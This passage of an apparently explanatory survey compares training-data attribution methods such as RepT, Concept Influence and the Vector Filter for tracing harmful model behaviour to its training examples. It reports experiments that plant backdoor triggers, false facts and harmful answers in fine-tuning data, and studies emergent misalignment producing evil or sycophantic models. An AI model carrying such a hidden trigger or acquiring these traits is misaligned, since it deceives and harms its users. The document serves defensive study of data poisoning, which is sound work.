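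Wang and colleagues also applied their method to Stable Diffusion, a much larger image generator, but retraining it was impractical, so they checked only whether the trained vectors reproduced the slow method's rankings. Text features were essential for this, whereas image features had mattered more on the smaller generator. Captions may have more influence on Stable Diffusion, or the slow method may rank images with similar captions too highly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their embedding inherits the slow method's errors. It also learns only ranks, so it cannot distinguish a picture that depends heavily on a few images from one that depends slightly on many.

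### Adding gradients to hidden states

Representation gradient tracing, or RepT, needs no trained encoder. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, join two vectors from the model under study. The first, $h$, is the hidden state of the last token of the prompt. The second, $g$, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state of the first token of the response, at the same layer. The score is the cosine of the joined vectors:

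$$s(q,z)=\frac{h(q)\cdot h(z)+g(q)\cdot g(z)}{\sqrt{\lVert h(q)\rVert^2+\lVert g(q)\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\lVert h(z)\rVert^2+\lVert g(z)\rVert^2}}$$

The hidden state represents the prompt, and the gradient indicates how the model's state would have to change to make the response more likely. RepT therefore includes some of the training signal that RepSim lacks. But RepT adds the similarity between hidden states to the similarity between gradients, whereas taking the product of two parameter gradients multiplies these similarities within each layer.

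The difference matters for contradictory examples. If a training example has the same hidden state as the query but exactly the opposite gradient, multiplying the two similarities gives a negative score. RepT's score is 0 if the hidden states and gradients have equal lengths, and 0.98 if the hidden states are ten times as long as the gradients. RepT's formula does not rescale the two parts, so a document that teaches the opposite of the model's answer can still rank near the top.

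Li and colleagues choose the layer by comparing the hidden states of adjacent layers on a small sample and taking the layer where the similarity is lowest. If there is no single lowest point, they use the last layer, which usually gave good results. The choice of layer hardly affected how well the method found harmful answers, but finding false facts worked better in layers that differed more from their neighbours.

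They tested RepT on three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. In one test, they hid 250 harmful answers among 4,750 ordinary instructions. In another, 5% of 5,000 prompts began with the trigger "TY" and had insulting responses. In a third, they mixed 900 ordinary examples with 100 false statements that replaced either silver with sodium or Canada with Korea. The table shows the range, across the three models, of AUPRC calculated over the top of each ranking.

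| Examples to find | Share of training data | RepT | Best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5% | 0.997–1.000 | 0.591–0.728 |
| Triggered insults | 5% | 1.000 | 0.050–0.113 |
| Sodium in place of silver | 10% | 0.988–0.998 | 0.588–0.723 |
| Korea in place of Canada | 10% | 0.932–0.962 | 0.540–0.748 |

The planted groups clearly caused the behaviour. Llama 2, for example, gave harmful answers to 0.53% of the test requests after fine-tuning on clean data and to 100% after fine-tuning on the mixture. But each group was easy to recognise, because every triggered prompt began with the same letters and the false statements all concerned silver or Canada. The researchers did not add matching examples with correct statements about silver or polite responses to the trigger, or retrain the models without the examples RepT ranked highest. RepT's scores therefore have the same limits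 as RepSim's near-perfect scores on simple triggers in 2024.

The main comparison also has no hidden-state baseline. In a separate test on harmful answers, the joined vector did better than the hidden state or the gradient alone, so the gradient helped there. It is less clear how much the gradient contributed to finding the false facts.

RepT can also show which words in a training example matter. It scales the gradient of each response token to length 1, adds up the scaled gradients for the query, and takes the dot product of that sum with the gradient of each token in the training example. When a poisoned model gave "Na" as the element with atomic number 47, the false "Na" got the highest scores in the retrieved examples.

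RepT saves the most compute when all of a model's parameters are fine-tuned, because its vectors do not grow with the number of trained parameters. For a fully fine-tuned Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140. With LoRA, RepT took 0.37 hours and LESS took 0.56. On the 70-billion-parameter version with LoRA, RepT was slightly slower than LESS but far more accurate at finding the harmful answers.

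### Replacing the query with a concept

Someone who wants to know why a model has become malicious is usually interested in malice, not in the wording of one malicious reply. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore measure a training example's influence on a concept. They represent the concept as a direction $v$ in the model's hidden states, taken for example from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a trait from those states. The concept's activation for a text is the dot product of $v$ and the text's hidden state $a$ at a chosen layer. Concept Influence puts the gradient of this activation in the place of the gradient of the query's loss:

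$$\tau_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(q)\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

With the minus sign, a positive score means that training on $z$ should strengthen the concept. The formula also needs a text $q$ on which to measure the activation. For $q$, Kowal and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's replies that showed the trait most strongly.

Concept Influence is no faster than an ordinary influence function, but simplifying it leads to two much faster scores. First, drop the inverse Hessian and apply the chain rule. If $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the hidden state for text $x$ with respect to the parameters, the score becomes

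$$-\,v^{\top}J(q)\,J(z)^{\top}\,\nabla_a L(z)$$

Replacing $J(q)J(z)^{\top}$ with the identity matrix leaves $-v\cdot\nabla_a L(z)$, which measures whether a training step would push the example's own hidden state towards $v$. In a single linear layer, $J(q)J(z)^{\top}$ is the identity multiplied by the similarity of the two texts' input activations. The replacement therefore keeps the error and discards the activation similarity, whereas RepSim does the reverse.

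The gradient should point roughly from the hidden state for the training response $y$ to the state for the response $y'$ that the model would give itself. Kowal and colleagues use this to replace the gradient with a difference between the two states. The result is a score from earlier work, the Projection Difference:

$$v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

The Vector Filter, $v\cdot a(x,y)$, is the Projection Difference without the term for the model's own response. It is equivalent to RepSim with a concept direction in place of the query. Suppose one training response has a projection of 6 where the model's own response has 5, and another has 4 where the model's own has 1. The Vector Filter ranks the first example higher, but the Projection Difference ranks the second higher because its projection exceeds that of the model's own response by 3 rather than 1.

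Kowal and colleagues call these scores first-order approximations of Concept Influence, but the derivation does not bound the error from replacing the matrix or the gradient, so the support for them is experimental. On 1,000 examples, the Vector Filter took 57 seconds, the Projection Difference 142, Concept Influence 1,170, and influence functions 1,161. The last two times exclude computing the inverse Hessian.

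### How well concept directions find harmful data

The main experiments were on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in general. Kowal and colleagues used four datasets, each half ordinary and half bad data. The bad data was extreme opinions in one dataset, and insecure code, dangerous medical advice and wrong solutions to math problems in the others. They ranked the examples in each dataset, retrained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B after removing either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked examples, and had another language model rate how evil or sycophantic the retrained models were.

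For Qwen2.5-7B and the evil trait, Concept Influence had the best results on all four datasets. The Projection Difference did better for sycophancy on the opinions and medical advice datasets, and both fast scores often beat influence functions when the training data resembled the trait. They were much less reliable on the mathematics data, where the Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely. A wrong sum is not openly malicious, so its hidden state may have no unusual projection onto an "evil" direction, even if training on many wrong sums makes a model more malicious.

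This test uses real retraining, but it covers only large groups and traits that a language model can rate. It also favours methods aimed directly at the trait, since the influence function estimates effects on the loss for particular replies. One such reply recommended a weapon for revenge but also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. For that reply, the influence function's top examples involved legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence retrieved texts about oppression, crime and conspiracy theories.

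On OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations, the simplest method, the Vector Filter, did best. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% that the Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8, only 1.5 points lower.

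A concept direction is most useful when the investigator already knows what to look for, but it can also be found without that knowledge. Kowal and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant a hidden trigger in a model with 33 million parameters, then looked for features of its hidden states that appeared only afterwards. Searching with these features, without any information about the trigger, found the poisoned examples with an AUPRC of up to 0.946. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) uses clustering to discover unexpected harmful behaviours and traces them to examples in preference data (pairs of responses). It then measures how far the harmful behaviour falls after retraining on modified data.
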